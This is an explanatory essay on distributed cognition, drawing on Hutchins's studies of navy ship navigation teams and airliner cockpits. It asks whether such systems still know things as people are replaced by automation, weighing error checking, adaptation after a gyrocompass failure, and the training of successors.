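# Distributed cognition and whether sociotechnical systems still know when humans drop out

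## What is distributed cognition, and what would it mean for a system to know something?

Distributed cognition is a theory in cognitive science that thinking, remembering and deciding can be spread across a group of people and their instruments. The cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed it in the 1980s and 1990s from fieldwork on the bridges of US Navy ships and in the cockpits of airliners. Researchers have since applied it to many workplaces where people, machines and procedures do a job together, an arrangement called a sociotechnical system.

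Blomberg's *Do socio-technical systems cognise?* summarises Hutchins's fieldwork on ship navigation. At the time, when a ship was close to land, about five people on the bridge worked out its position every few minutes. They sighted landmarks and drew the lines of sight on a chart, and the point where the lines crossed was the ship's position. With a satellite receiver and an electronic chart, an officer can read the position from a screen without anyone aboard working it out. It seems natural to say that the old team knew where the ship was. Does the new bridge know, and would it still know if the officer left?

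The answer depends partly on what one counts as the system and partly on what one means by knowing. Distributed cognition theory describes systems in fairly close detail, but explaining what knowing is also requires some philosophy.

### Units, states and nodes

In *Distributed Cognition*, Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) name two commitments that set the theory apart from older cognitive science. The first concerns the unit of analysis, the thing whose cognition a researcher describes. For most psychologists that is a single person, but Hollan and colleagues allow any set of elements that work together on the task, such as one person, a crew, or a crew with its instruments. The second concerns mechanisms, which for them can include handling objects and exchanging words and marks between people, as well as events in the brain. They write that "a process is not cognitive simply because it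 happens in a brain," and add that a process can still be cognitive when it happens between several brains.

Hutchins (2001), in the encyclopedia entry *Cognition, Distributed*, borrows a rule from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson for deciding where such a unit ends. The boundary should leave nothing inexplicable, which usually means drawing it where little information passes. The rule is useful but imperfect. Blomberg points out that the sailors who sighted the landmarks reported to the rest of the navigation team over a telephone circuit, which is a narrow channel, so applying the rule strictly would split the team. In practice researchers choose the unit to suit their question, and Hutchins lets the boundary shift as the work goes on. The bridge with the screen therefore looks quite different depending on whether the unit includes the satellites and the engineers who run them.

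Inside the unit, the researcher follows representational states. A representational state is a condition of some medium that stands for something in the task, such as a needle's place on a dial, a pencil line, a spoken number, or a memory. Perry, in *Some simple definitions in Distributed Cognition (DCog)*, traces the term to Hutchins, who also used "computation" broadly to mean the passage of representational states from one medium to another. For example, the direction of a lighthouse starts as an angle in a sighting device, then becomes a number that a sailor speaks, a number in a log, and finally a line on a chart. The medium changes at each step, but the information about the lighthouse is preserved. Hutchins's method is practical because many of the states in a larger system can be observed directly, as Hutchins notes of airliners in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, whereas a psychologist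 has to infer what goes on inside a mind.

A node is any person or device that receives, transforms or passes on a representational state. The sailor with the sighting device is a node, and so is the satellite receiver. A node need not be human, but sources differ on whether the system as a whole must include people. Zhang and Patel (2006) define a distributed cognitive system as a group of people interacting with artifacts. Hutchins's encyclopedia entry has a looser list of possible processors, from single neurons to groups of groups of persons.

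### Three kinds of distribution

Hollan and colleagues distinguish three ways a cognitive process can spread beyond one person's head. It can spread across the members of a group, it can combine what is inside a person with structure outside, and it can extend over time, so that the products of earlier events change the nature of later ones.

A queue at a counter is about the simplest case of cognition spread across people. Hutchins (2013), *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, treats it as a public memory for the order in which customers arrived. Each person only has to keep their place, so nobody has to remember the whole sequence. When somebody leaves, the line closes and the record is up to date again. A group organised in this way has abilities that one would not predict from its members alone, though these are not always better. Hutchins (1995), *Cognition in the Wild*, a book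 on ship navigation, concludes from computer simulations of communicating groups that more communication is not always an improvement.

The encyclopedia entry illustrates the combination of inner and outer structure with an example from navigation. Most people would use pencil and paper to work out the speed in knots (nautical miles per hour) of a ship that covers 1,500 yards in three minutes. An experienced navigator sees at once that the answer is 15, because the speed in knots equals the number of hundreds of yards covered in three minutes. The rule works because a nautical mile is roughly 2,000 yards and three minutes is a twentieth of an hour, so a ship making one knot covers about 101 yards in that time, which is close enough to 100 for the purpose.

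Suppose, though, that the ship covers 4,000 yards in seven minutes. The shortcut no longer applies, and the navigator turns to a nomogram, a printed sheet with a scale each for distance, time and speed. The navigator lays a straight edge across the two known values and reads the answer, about 17 knots, where the edge meets the remaining scale. The scales are logarithmic. Distance is speed multiplied by time, so

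log(distance) = log(speed) + log(time),

and a straight edge across suitably placed scales does the adding or subtracting as a matter of geometry. The navigator's own contribution is to find two marks, line up an edge and read a third mark. No one on the bridge performs a division. Hutchins insists on keeping these apart: the skills that a person needs to handle the tool are one thing, and the computation that the person and the tool achieve together is another. The design even rules out the slips that people make in algebra.

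The nomogram also shows how cognition can be distributed through time. Somebody once worked out the relation between the three quantities and printed it, and every later navigator starts from that result. Hutchins sees this as a general human strategy, in which people store partial solutions to common problems in their tools and so change the problems their successors face.

A similar and better-known idea in philosophy is the extended mind. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that if part of the world does a job we would readily call cognitive had it been done in the head, that part belongs to the cognitive process. Their main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere. Otto wants to visit a museum, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers contend that the notebook does for Otto what ordinary memory does for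 anyone else, so Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before opening it. Their reasons are that Otto always has the notebook to hand, can consult it easily and trusts what is in it without further thought. The belief is still Otto's, however. Even when they extend the idea to other people, such as a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite dishes, the beliefs belong to the customer. Hutchins doesn't assume that a cognitive system has such a centre. Some systems may have one clear centre, some several and some none, depending on how information flows through them. This difference matters when people leave the system. Without Otto, there is nobody whose memory the notebook could be, but Hutchins could still describe how information flows on a ship's bridge that has lost its plotter.

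Hutchins also maintains in the 2013 article that distributed cognition is a perspective on all cognition, and that no experiment could prove or disprove it because it makes no empirical claim. If that is right, it is easy to describe an automated bridge as a cognitive system. Doing so raises questions about which node does what, but it cannot establish that the bridge knows anything. Blomberg reports that the philosopher Ronald Giere accepts that the navigation team and its tools form a cognitive system, but still places the knowledge of the ship's position in the head of the plotter, and perhaps of one or two others. Whether a system can literally know something is a separate dispute, and it is hard to make progress on it while "know" has several meanings.

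### Three senses of "know"

In the weakest sense, knowing something means holding the information. A telephone "knows" a number stored in it, and a chart "knows" the depth of a channel. Lehrer (1990), in *Theory of Knowledge*, argues that this is not knowledge. If a clock stopped at noon some months ago and you happen to look at it at noon, your belief about the time is true, but you have the correct information only by luck. Lehrer adds that even if the clock is running properly, someone who has no idea whether it works has the information but does not know the time.

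In another sense, to know is to be able to do something reliably, which Lehrer calls competence. Mattey (2002) remarks in *2002 Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, second edition, Chapter 1* that people ascribe it very freely, saying that a spider knows how to catch flies or that a computer knows how to find a file. Philosophers disagree about how this relates to knowledge of facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* traces the modern debate to Gilbert Ryle, who argued in 1949 that knowing how is a distinct kind of knowledge. Ryle's opponents, the intellectualists, hold that it consists of knowing facts about ways to do the thing.

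In one example from that debate, an instructor points at a swimmer and correctly tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner now knows a fact about how to swim but may still be unable to swim. Intellectualists usually reply that the beginner has grasped the fact by observation, not in the practical way that guides movement. We don't need to settle this debate to discuss sociotechnical systems, because both sides have to accept that a company can own a perfect manual and still be unable to do the work.

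The most demanding sense of knowing is holding a justified belief that one understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* sets out the traditional analysis, in which a person knows a proposition when it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. Lehrer emphasises recognising that one's information is correct, and suggests checking this by asking "How do you know?" and judging how good the answer is. Lehrer excludes small children and simple machines because they cannot tell correct information from error, but counts any machine that can as a candidate for knowing.

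These three senses differ slightly from Lehrer's list, which also includes acquaintance, as in knowing a person or a city. When machines take over work, a system can know something in some of these three senses but not others. For example, a young navigator who never learned about logarithms might use the nomogram every day. The navigator and the sheet together hold the right speed and can produce it again for any distance and time on the scales, so they know it in the first two senses. But if asked how they know that the speed is 17 knots, the navigator can only say, "It's what the sheet gives." This is a poor justification, because the navigator would have read off a wrong speed with the same confidence if the printer had misplaced a scale. The pair therefore doesn't know the speed in the third sense, which requires justification. A larger system that includes the people who designed the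 sheet and can derive it does have that justification.

The officer at the screen is in much the same situation as the young navigator. The screen probably gives a better position than the pencil lines did. But anyone on the bridge could inspect the old team's grounds for a position, which were a log of bearings and a set of pencil lines, whereas most of the grounds for the screen's position lie in software and with engineers ashore.

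### Five abilities

A plain yes or no to "does the system know?" would hide most of this. It is more useful to ask what the system can do, and five abilities seem to cover the ground:

- to act correctly, so that the ship stays in the channel on one passage after another;
- to give grounds, so that "How do you know?" gets an answer with reasons in it;
- to catch errors, so that a wrong reading comes to light before it does harm;
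- to adapt to the unexpected, so that the work goes on when an instrument fails or the procedures do not fit;
- to train successors, so that newcomers can replace the people who leave.

Acting correctly belongs to the competence sense of "know". Giving grounds and catching errors are closer to Lehrer's requirement that a knower be able to tell truth from error. The remaining two owe more to Hutchins, whose *Cognition in the Wild* has whole chapters on how novices become navigators and how a team adapted after the information it received changed. Merely holding information is not on the list, because a telephone directory would then count as knowing something.

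The list is meant for comparing cases and does not rest on a settled definition of knowledge, because there currently isn't one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* reports that no analysis has won wide acceptance, and that some philosophers doubt whether knowledge can be analysed at all. Read as a definition, the list would have faults. A navigator who teaches badly may still know where the ship is, but the list includes training because without it a system's knowledge lasts only as long as its present staff. Requiring grounds also favours knowledge that people can put into words. A helmsman who steers well but explains it badly is hardly ignorant, and Hutchins complained that anthropologists who studied what people can say about their knowledge had lost sight of skill.

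So a system that fails on one ability should not be judged on that alone. Most of the abilities come in degrees, and a system may be strong in some and weak in others. The list also doesn't specify who or what must supply them, so a machine that catches errors counts as much as a sailor who does. But one does have to decide beforehand which people and machines the system includes, and how much time it has. An officer and a screen may be unable to explain a strange position that they could explain with the manufacturer's engineers in a day or two, though a ship near rocks may have only a few minutes.

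## How does a ship's navigation team know where the ship is?

Hutchins came to study navigation partly by chance. According to his introduction to *Cognition in the Wild*, he had spent most of a week in November 1980 below the waterline of a US Navy ship, studying what its steam plant operators knew. He went up to the bridge for the last few hours of the voyage to Seattle, partly for some cold fresh air. There he wrote down all 61 engine and helm commands given in the 75 minutes from the first slowing of the engines to their shutdown, but he was more interested in the group of sailors working out where the ship was.

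Hutchins began the research proper in 1984, when he was a civilian psychologist at a Navy laboratory in San Diego, free to choose his own subject. He had also navigated racing yachts. He set out to study how individuals think at work, and realised only after his first period at sea how much it mattered that the thinking was spread over a team. The book centres on a helicopter transport that he calls the *Palau*. He invented the ship's and sailors' names but transcribed the sailors' conversations from audio recordings. His account has some outside support from a commenter in the forum thread *The Technology of Team Navigation*, who saw the work done on US Navy bridges between 1972 and 1987 and recognised the procedure he describes.

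### The fix cycle

On the open sea, one person usually navigates alone. Near land, the ship has less room to manoeuvre and the calculations can become too much for one person, so a team takes over. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe a team of up to ten people on the *Palau* who repeat a sequence of steps about every three minutes. Each repetition produces a fix, a position worked out from observations made at one moment. Hutchins calls the sequence the fix cycle.

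The cycle starts with the navigators estimating where the ship will be at the next observation and choosing three landmarks whose lines will cross there at steep angles. If two lines cross at a shallow angle, a small error in one of them moves the crossing point a long way. Hutchins, in *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, describes how navigators reason about this choice by tracing possible lines with a finger, on the chart or in the air above it. The tracing isn't formally part of the job, but it is how they agree on which landmarks to use.

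Two bearing takers stand outside, one on each side of the ship. Each has an alidade, a telescopic sight with a compass scale that the ship's gyrocompass keeps lined up with true north. A gyrocompass finds north with a spinning rotor, so the magnetism of the ship's steel does not disturb it. When the mark comes over the telephone circuit, the bearing taker reads off the landmark's bearing, its direction in degrees clockwise from north. Due north is 000 and due east is 090.

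The bearing taker reports the three digits by telephone to a recorder on the bridge, who writes them in the bearing log and repeats them aloud. The plotter, at the chart table, sets the bearing on a hoey, a protractor with a long movable arm. He slides the hoey over the chart until the arm passes through the printed landmark and the base lines up with the chart's north, then draws a short pencil line near where he expects the ship to be. If the bearing is right, the ship must be somewhere on that line, so navigators call it a line of position. Two such lines are enough to fix the ship's position, and the team draws a third as a check.

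Meanwhile, another sailor measures the depth of the water, and from time to time the team compares the visual fix with radar and other sources. The navigator and an assistant supervise. According to Keller and Bazerman, some of the senior people understand every job in the team, but nobody is aware of everything going on at any one moment.

### What the triangle can and cannot show

In practice, the three lines rarely meet at a single point. They usually form a small triangle, and a smaller triangle indicates a better fix.

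Put the ship at the centre of a grid, with three landmarks each two nautical miles away, bearing 000, 090 and 225 degrees. If all three readings are correct, the lines cross exactly at the ship. Now suppose that the bearing taker reads the first as 003 instead of 000. The plotter's line still passes through the landmark, but it leans by three degrees and misses the ship by

2 × sin 3° ≈ 0.105 nautical mile, or about 194 metres.

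The other two lines still cross at the ship. The bad line crosses them elsewhere, so the three lines form a triangle with sides of about 194, 205 and 290 metres. On a 1:20,000 chart, the longest side would be about a centimetre and a half, which the plotter would easily see. If the plotter had used only the first two landmarks, their lines would have crossed 194 metres from the ship, and nothing on the chart would have shown that the position was wrong.

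If one reading is wrong, the ship is at one corner of the triangle, but the lines don't show which corner, so someone has to recheck the readings and decide which is wrong. The check also works best against errors that affect one bearing at a time. If all three bearings are wrong by the same three degrees, each line misses the ship by 194 metres and the triangle becomes much larger, with two sides of about 660 metres and one of about 940. The plotter is unlikely to miss a triangle that size, but looking for a single bad reading won't help because all three are wrong.

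With different landmarks, a shared error can leave no triangle. Suppose the landmarks bear 315, 000 and 045 degrees, and the middle one is 2 miles off and the others about 1.41 miles. The ship and the landmarks then lie on one circle. By a theorem of school geometry, turning each line about its landmark by the same angle makes all three meet at another point on that circle. An error of three degrees in every bearing therefore gives a fix that looks perfect but is again 194 metres from the ship. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which checks that look separate all fail for the same reason.

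Such errors can come from mistakes in routine setup. *Piloting*, a chapter in a standard US navigation manual, tells plotters who use another kind of plotting arm to line it up with a meridian on the chart and set it to 000 every time they change charts. If a plotter set it wrongly, every line on the new chart would be off by the same angle. The best protection is a position from a separate source. According to the forum commenter, a second team elsewhere on board plotted the ship's position by radar at the same time, for comparison and as a backup if visibility suddenly fell.

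### How the team caught its errors

The psychologist Colleen Seifert and Hutchins watched navigation teams aboard several ships. Their paper *Learning from Error* (1989) reports surprisingly high rates of error, but all the teams did their job satisfactorily because they found and corrected virtually every mistake before it left the team. The finished fixes therefore showed little sign of the errors. The paper gives no counts, so the error rates can't be compared with a machine's, but it explains in some detail how the teams detected their mistakes.

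To catch an error, a person must be able to see or hear it, or some sign of it. They must also know what to expect and be paying attention. Perspective matters too, because people who think about the same number differently will notice different things wrong with it. A bearing taker can treat a bearing as three digits on a scale. The plotter has to turn those digits back into a direction on the chart, and so can notice that a reading makes no sense even when the bearing taker does not.

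On these ships, access and knowledge tended to go together because of how sailors moved through the jobs. Novices began with the simplest job, collecting readings, and as they improved they moved on to the jobs that process those readings. A sailor's career followed the same path as the data, so anyone who received a bad number had usually done the job that produced it and knew how people go wrong there. Seifert and Hutchins add that this alignment is not a necessary feature of such systems and that apparently no one intended it.

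The same experience helps with diagnosis. In one of their examples, it is noon and the ship is already directly west of the harbour entrance when somebody asks a novice how far west it should go to be back in harbour at 1600. The novice measures how far the ship travels in an hour and marks off four such lengths from the entrance. A more experienced quartermaster (the Navy's rating for navigation specialists) sees the mark and points out that the ship cannot go that far west and still be back by 1600.

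Suppose, with made-up figures, that the ship is 10 miles out and makes 10 knots. The novice's mark lies 40 miles from the harbour, so the ship would reach it at 1500 and get home at 1900. The right method is to set aside the hour the ship needs to return from its current position, then spend half of the remaining three hours going west. The ship then turns back at 1330, 25 miles out, and arrives on time at 1600. In the paper's interpretation, the novice had solved a more familiar problem, how far the ship is from a given place, and did not know how to turn the solution into advice on the course. An expert who recognises this can explain what the novice is missing. Simply rubbing out the mark would have protected the voyage, but the novice would have learned little from it.

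Seifert and Hutchins see this as more than a fortunate side effect. A working team has to do its job and also train new members, because experienced people leave and inexperienced ones arrive. As long as people learn on the job, some errors are inevitable, and the team can use them for teaching. Everyone within earshot may learn from a correction, including someone who will later have to correct others. Corrections don't always teach well, though, because the person who spots a mistake has their own job to do in the same few minutes and sometimes has time only to complain or to tell the other person to do better.

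Each arrangement that catches errors has a drawback. Working within sight and hearing of one another helps people notice mistakes but also distracts them. Training everyone in the other jobs takes time. On one ship the Navy assigned a qualified navigator as an evaluator, who watched the work and judged whether the results matched the world outside, without doing any of the calculations. This gave the team an independent check but left one less skilled person to do the work, and the evaluator might find an error later than someone doing the work would have. Seifert and Hutchins knew of no way to quantify these trade-offs.

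One of their proposals was to show all 360 degrees on the compass display at the bearing taker's station, which showed only part of the circle. The full circle would help the bearing taker remember which direction a number represents and notice an absurd reading. But a bearing taker who knows roughly what the answer should be may also begin to see that answer on the scale. The reading would then be less independent of the plotter's expectations, so the fix triangle would be a weaker check.

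AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of a 1990 chapter by Hutchins, notes that the real division of labour looked very little like the formal one, because people kept helping with one another's tasks. *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, an analysis based on Hutchins's book, describes senior sailors overseeing, assisting and at times taking over the work of juniors, which was easy because their stations were close together. Several people could therefore hold or check the same information, and Hutchins thought this overlap of knowledge made the team robust when one person failed. It is less obvious whether the overlap would also help when an instrument that everybody relied on failed, and Hutchins happened to be aboard with a video camera when one did.

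### The loss of the gyrocompass

The ship was entering a harbour through a narrow channel when an engineering breakdown disabled its main gyrocompass. The alidades still worked as sights, but their scales no longer stayed aligned with north, so the bearing takers could only measure relative bearings, the angles between the ship's heading and each landmark. To plot these on the chart, the team first had to add the ship's true heading, and for that it had to fall back on a magnetic compass.

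A magnetic compass has two known errors. Variation is the local difference between magnetic north and true north. Deviation comes from the magnetic surroundings of the compass aboard the ship and changes with the ship's heading, so navigators measure it in advance and post the results on a card near the compass. The full sum is

true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing,

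minus 360 whenever the total passes a full circle. To take made-up figures again, suppose the compass reads 215, deviation is 3, variation is 14, and the landmark lies 251 degrees clockwise from the bow. The total is 483, so the true bearing is 123.

Nobody on the bridge had needed to do this sum while the gyrocompass was working. People under pressure can organise it in several ways. Adding all four numbers afresh for each of three landmarks takes nine additions per fix. Because the ship has only one heading at the moment of observation, it is quicker to add the first three terms once and then add the result to each relative bearing, which takes five additions. The recorder can do some of the adding before passing a number to the plotter, or the plotter can do it all.

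Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, uses the episode to question the common assumption that work gets organised because somebody thinks about the task and draws up a plan. The team went through what he calls a "rather chaotic search" among ways of doing the arithmetic and sharing it out, and arrived at a stable arrangement of the kind one would, in retrospect, hope for from a good designer. Some parts of it seemed to come from conscious reflection, but the division of the mental work came from individuals adapting to what each took to be the needs of their own task, without thinking about the whole.

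A recorder who sees the plotter falling behind might add two of the numbers before reading out the result. If the plotter comes to expect the partial sum and stops doing that step, they have a new division of labour that neither of them proposed.

Hutchins concludes that the organisation itself discovered the solution before any of the participants did. The evidence supports the claim that no one planned the division of labour, but saying that the organisation "discovered" it is a stronger claim. People who cut across a lawn wear a sensible path that none of them designed, and few of us would say that the walkers collectively discovered it. Button (1997), in *Book Review*, describes *Cognition in the Wild* as in effect two books "uneasily moored alongside one another", an ethnography of navigation and a set of exhortations to cognitive science. A reader can accept the record of who did what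 on the bridge and still doubt that an organisation can discover things. That doubt matters less for the present question because the system did adapt, which is all the working test requires.

### "Add three to everything"

The team had trouble sharing out the arithmetic, and for a long time its calculation was also wrong because it left out the deviation term. Hutchins (2007), in *Enaction, imagination, and insight*, counts 38 lines of position that the crew plotted without this term while trying different versions of the calculation. At three lines to a fix, that is twelve or thirteen fixes.

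The plotter could see something was wrong. He complained to a colleague of "monstrous frigging god-damned triangles" and said he was trying to work out which line was off. This search could not work because leaving the same three degrees out of every bearing makes all the lines wrong, as the example with three shared errors shows. The team checked each line for at least one possible source of error and found nothing.

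The plotter then began to experiment on the chart. He put a finger on one landmark as a pivot and turned the arm of the hoey slightly clockwise, which made the triangle smaller. He moved the hoey to the second landmark and did the same. Then he said the third bearing, 120 degrees, to himself and began to set the arm to it. Partway through, he breathed in sharply and stopped. He went to the helm, where the deviation table was posted, and came back saying, "add three to everything."

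The sailor timing the bearings asked whether this was because they were now measuring relative bearings. The plotter said no, it was because of the southwest heading. He redrew the three lines with three degrees added to each, and the triangle was small. The team then reorganised its work to include deviation and gradually regained its ability to plot accurate positions.

Hutchins had analysed the episode in *Cognition in the Wild* as a series of computations, but he later admitted that this failed to explain how the plotter found the missing term, because nothing in the computations shows the team getting closer to it. His newer explanation starts with the plotter's hand movements. Turning the hoey's arm clockwise gives a larger number on its scale. Hutchins suggests that the plotter still had the two small clockwise turns in mind when he looked at the scale, and so saw that every bearing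 needed to be slightly larger. That would have made it easy to think of deviation, a small number that navigators add to a compass heading.

Hutchins labels the crucial step as speculation, and the video cannot confirm it. A simpler account is that the plotter, like any trained navigator, already knew about deviation and finally remembered it. Hutchins says that "remembered" or "noticed" could replace "discovered". On either account, one experienced person made the connection at a chart table, where he could try out lines without committing to them, so this half of the solution did not arise unnoticed from small adjustments.

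The episode also shows why merely holding information is not one of the five abilities. The table of deviations was on the bridge while the system plotted 38 bad lines, so in the weakest sense of "know", the system knew the missing term.

### Which abilities rested on people

Of the five abilities, acting correctly depended least on people. When everything worked, an instrument and a cable could have replaced a sailor who read a scale and repeated three digits, and a satellite receiver can now find the position without the whole cycle. People can also manage without most of the equipment. Keller and Bazerman recount Hutchins's comparison with Micronesian navigators, who find their way without a chart, using the stars and islands that they picture beyond the horizon. The team on the *Palau* needed both its people and its instruments, but other combinations can produce a good position.

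The team recorded the grounds for a position in the log and in pencil lines on the chart, but only the people on the bridge could explain them to someone who asked. Hutchins goes further and argues that three lines on a chart count as a fix only because someone with the right training sees them as one. That may be true of paper charts, but it does not rule out a machine that stores the bearings and reports how it combined them.

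Handling errors took both geometry and human judgment. When the three lines drawn on the chart don't meet at a point, they form a triangle that makes the discrepancy visible, and a computer could measure that triangle just as well as a person. People decided that a triangle was too big, worked out which reading or procedure had caused it, and told the person responsible. Their success depended on having done one another's jobs. But people had also made most of these errors, and even the trained crew forgot to account for deviation.

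After the ship lost its gyrocompass, adapting depended almost entirely on people, because the equipment could not take on new arithmetic or reassign tasks. The adaptation was slow for a ship in a narrow channel, and it required someone who understood what the bearings meant as well as how to pass them on.

Training successors depended entirely on people, and it is the ability that would be easiest to lose without noticing. No one on the bridge had a separate teaching job. Novices learned by doing simple tasks they could be trusted with, near others who had once done the same tasks and could hear when they went wrong. An instrument that took bearings more accurately than a novice would improve the fix from the first day, but it would also remove the job in which future plotters learned what a bearing is and how people misread one.

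## How does a cockpit remember its speeds, and what is lost as people leave it?

Each person's contribution to the system's knowledge is easier to identify in an airliner's cockpit than in a ship's large navigation team. Hutchins, who holds a commercial pilot's certificate, observed over 100 flights from airline cockpits. To show how a cockpit works as a cognitive system, he chose one small task, setting the speeds, which two pilots do before every landing of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet. His description follows an airline's operations manual, and he admits that it is somewhat stylised. He never saw a crew fail to set its speeds, but he doesn't report how often crews set them wrongly.

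### Why speeds and wing settings must match

A wing shaped for fast cruising produces too little lift at low speed. Before landing, pilots extend slats from the front edge of the wing and flaps from the rear edge, which enlarge the wing and let the aircraft fly more slowly. Each slat and flap setting has a minimum manoeuvring speed, which is a reasonable margin above the speed at which the aircraft would stall, meaning that the wing could no longer hold it up. An aircraft always loses height in a stall, so stalling near the ground is very dangerous.

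Extending the slats and flaps early, while the aircraft is still flying fast, puts heavy loads on them. Pilots following the manual extend each setting near its minimum speed, so they have to change the wing in stages as they slow the aircraft. The landing speed has to be high enough for the pilots to control the aircraft and climb away if they cannot land, but low enough for them to stop on the runway.

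All of these speeds depend on weight. For a given wing setting, lift grows with the square of speed, so to a good approximation

speed needed ∝ √weight.

An aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel, and it carries a different load on each flight, so the crew needs a new set of speeds for every landing.

### From the weight display to the flap handle

The work starts 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while the pilots still have time to spare. The pilot who is not flying reads the weight display, which shows 121,600 pounds in Hutchins's example. The cockpit has a booklet of speed cards, usually one for every 2,000 pounds. Each card lists the speeds for its weight, so nobody has to calculate them. The pilot opens the booklet at the 122,000-pound card and posts it where both pilots can see it. The rounding changes the landing speed by only about a fifth of a knot.

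The pilot not flying then reads the speeds aloud, and the pilot flying repeats them. Each slides four markers, called speed bugs, around the rim of their own airspeed dial. The first goes to 227 knots, the minimum speed with slats and flaps retracted. The others go to 177 for slats alone, 152 for slats with 15 degrees of flap, and 128 for landing with 40 degrees of flap.

Ten or fifteen minutes later the aircraft begins to slow, and the needle on each dial moves towards the first bug. As it gets close, the pilot flying calls for the next wing setting by name. The other pilot checks that the speed is suitable and moves the flap handle to the matching label. Neither pilot now needs to read the numbers on the dial, because the bugs divide it into regions. A trained pilot sees each region as a wing setting, although the dial has no such labels.

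A fifth marker, the orange "salmon bug", shows the target speed. On the final approach, the pilot not flying has to speak up whenever the speed is more than five knots off target. The base of the salmon bug covers about ten knots of the scale, five on each side of the target, so the speed is within limits if the needle points at any part of the bug. The pilot can see this at a glance, without having to subtract a target of 128 knots from a reading of 132.

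Apparently nobody designed the bug for this purpose. An engineer who wrote the specifications for the equivalent instrument on the Boeing 757 and 767 told Hutchins that they don't state the width of the bug's base. The engineers drew it that wide so that the bug would be easy to find but would never hide more than one large mark on the scale.

### Whose memory is it?

Speed bugs change the pilot's task into one that needs less memory. The pilot only has to judge whether the needle is close to a marker, instead of remembering the number 152, reading the number under the needle and comparing the two. The pilot's memory is no better than before, so Hutchins thinks it is a mistake to call the bugs memory aids, as people usually do. He ascribes the memory to the cockpit, because the crew creates a representational state that the system keeps and that later guides what the crew does. He suspects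 that the pilots also remember the speeds to some extent in the ordinary way, but says he has no evidence of how well or for how long.

By that definition, an alarm clock remembers when its owner wants to get up. Hutchins has a good argument that studying only the pilots' heads would not explain why the flaps moved at the right moment. The argument is weaker support for saying that the cockpit remembers in any richer sense than storing a number, since a speed bug also keeps its position when it is set wrongly.

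The cockpit also lets people check the numbers it stores, because it holds the same information in several places. The weight printed on the card stays a few inches from the weight display for the rest of the approach. When one pilot repeats the numbers, the other hears what that pilot is about to set. On the final approach, both pilots follow a checklist in which they compare their bugs with each other's and with the card.

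Some checks are by-products of how the crew divides its work. One pilot calls for the flaps and the other moves the handle, probably because extending the flaps tilts the nose and the pilot flying needs both hands for the controls. This also gives the second pilot a reason to look at the speed. Hutchins doubts that anyone could predict how many further checks a crew will make, since this depends on how much time they have and whether things seem to be going well. No one is assigned these checks, so an engineer who automates the assigned tasks could easily leave them out.

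### Taking the people out one step at a time

The thought experiment below is this report's own, because Hutchins did not follow this cockpit through successive stages of automation. In it, a device can take over any step that a person performs. *A socio-technical analysis of functional properties in a joint cognitive system* (Adriaensen, Patriarca and colleagues, 2019) similarly treats aircraft systems and artefacts as agents in its model of a DC-9 cockpit.

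Suppose that the aircraft weighs 121,600 pounds but someone opens the booklet at 102,000. By the square-root rule, every speed comes out about nine per cent too low:

| Wing setting | Correct card (knots) | Wrong card, estimated (knots) |
|---|---|---|
| Slats and flaps retracted | 227 | 208 |
| Slats only | 177 | 162 |
| Slats and 15 degrees of flap | 152 | 139 |
| Landing, 40 degrees of flap | 128 | 117 |

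If the pilots stop reading the speeds aloud, each copies them silently from the card. If the pilot flying misreads 227 as 217, the other pilot no longer hears the wrong number repeated back. The two dials will disagree, but the checklist that makes the pilots compare them comes on the final approach, after they have begun to use the bugs. Some airlines require an earlier check when the slats first come out. The wrong card is still fairly easy to catch, since it shows 102,000 right next to a display that shows 121,600.

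When pilots no longer set the speed bugs by hand, a computer takes the weight, looks up the speeds and draws the marks on both pilots' screens. It stores the speeds better than the old arrangement did, and it never opens the booklet at the wrong page or swaps two digits. But both screens show copies of one result, so comparing them no longer catches errors in that result, only faults in the screens.

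A wrong weight can still cause a large error. If someone entered a load 20,000 pounds too low before departure, the computer would produce the speeds in the right-hand column. The old crew would also have chosen the wrong card, because it would have matched the display. Their remaining protection was that two people had to find, say and set the numbers, and one of them might have thought that 208 was low for such a full aircraft. The computer prevents many small slips but leaves fewer occasions to notice a rare large mistake. Which cockpit is safer depends on how common each kind of error is, which a thought experiment can't establish.

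Without a second pilot, the remaining pilot both decides on a wing setting and moves the handle, so nobody else checks the request against their own reading of the speed. A pilot who has confused two of the speed marks must find the mistake while still believing the wrong mark is right. A device could take over the speed warnings on the final approach, but if its target is wrongly set to 117 knots, it will give no warning while the aircraft flies at 117. A second pilot would see the same wrong target, but might also notice that the nose was unusually high.

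Airlines removed one crew member long before the current proposals for smaller crews. The flight engineer looked after systems such as fuel and electrical power, but in later aircraft computers took over many of the engineer's tasks, and the post often disappeared. Hazlehurst (2003), in *The Cockpit as Multiple Activity System*, analysed about two minutes of simulator video in which the three-person crew of a Boeing 727 ran through the checklist before take-off while still looking for the runway. The engineer had a finger on the first item before anyone called for the list. When the captain broke off to ask about the taxiway, the engineer waited until the question was settled and then read out the interrupted item again. The engineer was keeping the place in the checklist for two people who were often interrupted, which is easy to miss if the job is described as monitoring the fuel. A screen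 can also do this, provided that its designer knows it is needed.

The engineer could also make serious mistakes. Hazlehurst quotes a 1984 account of another simulator flight, in which the crew had to dump fuel before landing. The engineer calculated a dumping time that was about a third of what was needed, and the captain accepted it. The engineer later noticed that the aircraft was much too heavy, was interrupted, and returned to the problem shortly before landing. After rechecking the sums for a minute and a half, the engineer announced that the weight computer must be at fault. The engineer had compared the two figures but rejected the correct one, and the simulated aircraft landed 77,000 pounds too heavy.

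**Without the first pilot.** The computer now compares the measured speed with the stored speeds and moves the flaps itself, so it doesn't need dials or bugs. The numbers 227, 177, 152 and 128 are still in its memory and guide what happens later, so by Hutchins's definition the cockpit still remembers its speeds. But no pilot compares those numbers with experience of earlier landings, the feel of the aircraft or the view from the window. If the weight is wrong, the speeds will be wrong too, and the computer will still fly them precisely.

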